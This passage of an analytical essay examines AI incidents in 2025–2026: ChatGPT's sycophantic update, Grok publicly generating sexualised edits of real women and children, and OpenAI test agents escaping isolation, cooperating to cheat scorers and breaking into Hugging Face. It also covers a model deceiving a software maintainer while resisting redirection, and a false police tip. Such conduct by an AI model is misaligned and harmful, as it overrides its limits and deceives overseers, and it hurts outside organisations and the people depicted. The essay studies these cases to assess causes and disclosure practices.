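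How much harm followed the update is unclear. The examples that circulated at the time were alarming, but some came from people who were testing the model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays one from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT supplied affirmations that celebrated hunger. The exchange is evidence of how the model would respond, but not of harm to someone with the disorder. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that at least eight American states have since sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, including its agreeable manner, but does not link their claims to this update.

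OpenAI first changed the instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, late on the Sunday after the release, and says that this quickly removed much of the problem. The next day it began to restore the model's previous version. So a change outside the model helped, but the company did not consider it enough. The app and its users were the same before and after the withdrawal, but the model was different. The flaw was in the model's behaviour, and the release process failed to catch it. This is one of the clearer cases against the strong form of the claim.

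The amount of harm still depended on what people used ChatGPT for. OpenAI admitted that it had not focused on deeply personal advice, a use that had grown over the previous year. It added sycophancy tests to its release checks and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to offer some updates first to volunteers who would give direct feedback.

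### Image edits in public replies

The next case depended much more on the product. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on X, the social network Musk also owns. In late December 2025, users began asking that account to alter photographs of real women and children, for instance to put them in bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

Software that could make such pictures already existed, and Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier judged the marginal risk of open models to be substantial for this kind of image. X made these pictures easier to produce and gave them an audience. The photographs were already on the site, and a request could be as short as "put her in a bikini". Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images* notes that the surge followed the launch of a one-click editing feature. Because the requests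 and results were public, other users could see that a request worked and copy it, and the picture could reach people who knew the woman in it. Musk joined in early on by reposting generated images of himself and others in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

The *New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, each estimated how many sexualized images Grok made. The *Times* published its estimate in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the CCDH's counts.

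| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 9 days | 11 days, from 29 December |
| Images Grok made | Over 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Who was counted | Women | Women, men and children |
| Sexualised share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Sexualised images | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

The two totals are closer than they look. The newspaper's figure of 1.8 million was deliberately cautious, and The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH's figure included almost two million images of women.

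CCDH drew 20,000 images at random, used AI to help classify them, found that 12,995 were sexualised, and scaled that up to an estimate of about three million. Sampling error could shift this total by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate of 23,000 images of children is less certain because it corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000, and any mistakes in telling teenagers from young adults would add to that uncertainty. CCDH also did not assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, so the three million figure is not a count of victims.

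X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical barriers to undressing people on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. It also blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal, so whether Grok would make the picture depended on the user's country. But the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress real people after 14 January despite the restrictions on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

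Victims and regulators protested, and X faced international pressure. The US House of Representatives entered the *New York Times* article into the record of a hearing in February 2026. CCDH's sample ended before the restrictions of 14 January, so it does not measure the effect of those restrictions or of the regulators' pressure.

I would be wary of calling this purely a failure of deployment, even though the feature and the public replies explain the scale well. A model that refused to undress anyone would have made few of these pictures even with the same button. The counts also start with the pictures that Grok posted, so they don't show what xAI tested before the launch or whether anyone there objected.

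### Agents that reached real organisations

In both of those cases the harm came after release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models caused damage while the company was still testing them. OpenAI was measuring how well they could attack software so that it could decide what safeguards they would need. Each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task without internet access, but hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

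The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with tests of this kind, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

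OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in to a combination of flaws in the test environment that OpenAI did not know about and its failure to apply the safeguards and monitoring that it uses elsewhere. In late May, one team had also noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related fault in July did not grasp what that meant. Axios adds that a security alert on 27 June led staff to the same activity, and that they decided the test could continue.

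The models themselves contributed to the incident by seldom giving up when they could not solve a task honestly, and some agents moved on to riskier methods. OpenAI found that training had probably encouraged this, because models had sometimes earned rewards for cheating. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22 per cent), and some of these may have had no known solution. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

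After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model would compromise computer systems in this setting. ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. This effect is far larger than the factor of about 1.5 that Järviniemi and colleagues found for single features of a simulated setting, and it is the best evidence here that deployment matters. However, it comes from OpenAI's own test, and the company published the ratio without the underlying rates.

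OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. But it improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so this doesn't show that the monitors it had in July would have done as well.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control, found in about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. About 1,200 agents helped one another to cheat, and 700 joined the attack. The most common aim in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had read about a check that would reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so much of the attack could not have improved their scores.

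OpenAI did not pay the reviewers, but it set the scope of their work. They looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June. They also did not assess the safeguards or check OpenAI's report, which they had not seen before it was published. Their review therefore provides good independent evidence about what the agents did, but very little about how the company performed.

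Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a *Fortune* article, describes a later analysis of the scoring by three outside academics, including Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin. An agent that admitted defeat got the same failing mark as one caught cheating. If undetected cheating scores 1 and everything else scores 0, cheating has a higher average score than admitting defeat, however small the chance of success. If that chance is one in ten, a penalty of just over 0.11 points for detected cheating would make admitting defeat the better choice. Test marks do not themselves retrain a model, so the scoring explains the behaviour only if the agents had already learned to pursue high marks. OpenAI's findings about training suggest that they had.

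Other developers had similar incidents, though the mix of causes varied. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed break-ins by their models during testing. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 encountered a fault in the test's set-up and then released harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*.

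Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes a later disclosure that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. This could happen because the test let the model fill in forms on live websites, and it took no special skill or determination. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective.

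Mythos 5's behavior is much harder to blame on the setting. During an AISI test, the model used false identities to try to deceive a real software maintainer. Anthropic found it "very difficult" to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. Anthropic also says its newer models are less likely to act this way. If that is right, it is another sign that the tendency comes partly from the model, as AISI's simulated out-of-scope attacks had suggested.

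In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects talk of "rogue" AI. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

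OpenAI first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. It later came to see the main cause as models using unacceptable methods on hard tasks, as it explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The state's account and the company's are easier to reconcile than the lawsuit suggests, because a developer that knows its model cheats persistently has more reason to isolate it properly.

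The next incident fits both accounts. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another internal model allegedly got out of its test environment. IBTimes UK, citing the complaint, reports that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the training run continued for two more hours because nothing stopped it automatically.

### What a single case can establish

One well-documented incident is enough to prove that something can happen. The July 2026 incident proved that agents can co-operate to attack an outside company without instructions. Case reports are also useful for identifying mechanisms. The agents attacked a real company because they were wrong about how a test marked their answers, which would have been hard to learn from a benchmark.

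Incident reports seldom include the total number of runs, so readers usually can't calculate an incident rate from them. Eighty incidents would be a reason to stop testing if they occurred in 10,000 test runs, a rate of one in 125, but might not be if they occurred in 10 million, a rate of one in 125,000. Models are also hard to compare without the number of runs. Greenblatt reports that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity in the Hugging Face incident and an unreleased model for most of the rest. This could be because Sol was much safer or because OpenAI was running fewer copies of it.

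An incident report also cannot show what would have happened with another model or a better-run company. OpenAI's 100-fold result comes closest, but it came from an experiment in which the company went back and deliberately changed the setting. Warnings are especially easy to misjudge in hindsight, because investigators who know how an incident ended can nearly always find someone who noticed something. To judge whether OpenAI's staff were careless in June, one would need to know how many similar alerts they received that month and how many came to nothing.

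### Which incidents become public

The cases in this section are well known partly because outsiders could see them. ChatGPT's users could read its flattery. Grok posted its pictures on a public site, where researchers could count them, whereas pictures made privately in an app leave no public record. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents.

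OpenAI acknowledged some later incidents only after others had reported them, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. Its agents had taken over a disused German wiki that spring, which its officials knew but did not disclose. The company said the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. In September it introduced a framework for publishing such cases and released six reports, warning that they were not comprehensive and did not show how often models misbehave. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies' disclosures have often come weeks or months late.

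The organisations affected also influence what the public learns. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI generally withholds their names when it thinks they need protection and lets them decide whether to come forward. A bank or hospital may prefer to stay quiet. *What Also Happened*, by the blogger thezvi, criticises slow disclosure and cites an Axios report whose count of cases under review is far larger than other reported counts.

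| What someone counted | Number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of control that OpenAI had made public by November 2026 | 27 | IBTimes UK, from the complaint |
| Losses of control during testing that OpenAI admitted to California | Over 80 | California Attorney General |
| Cases of agents from leading laboratories leaving their test environments | Over 100 | Financiarul, from *Fortune* |
| Security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining | Tens of thousands | thezvi, from Axios |

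These numbers do not contradict one another, because they count different things. An incident under examination may turn out to be trivial, and IBTimes UK points out that 80 losses of control does not mean 80 successful attacks. But if the first two rows are right, OpenAI had published only about a third of the cases it knew of, and there is no reason to think those cases were typical.

A list of headlines can also obscure how severe each incident was. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) includes an agent that got into an Australian portal for health-spending statistics, though the government said the agent had reached no personal information. It also lists a failed attempt to hack an Education Department website and agents reading public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission. These incidents all involved governments, but none did damage comparable to the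 attack on Hugging Face.

The selection of reported incidents also makes companies that disclose more look worse, since a developer that never looks for such incidents will have none to report. It also favours sudden, strange events over slow, ordinary ones. A patient who recovers late after following a chatbot's bad advice will probably never be counted, and neither will one who avoids an illness by following good advice. Newspaper cases are therefore a poor basis for deciding whether AI does more harm through dramatic failures or common mistakes.

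METR has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Independent researchers would preferably conduct these investigations, or at least review them. Investigators would ask what drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced it. The log would be more useful if it also recorded the runs in which nothing went wrong.
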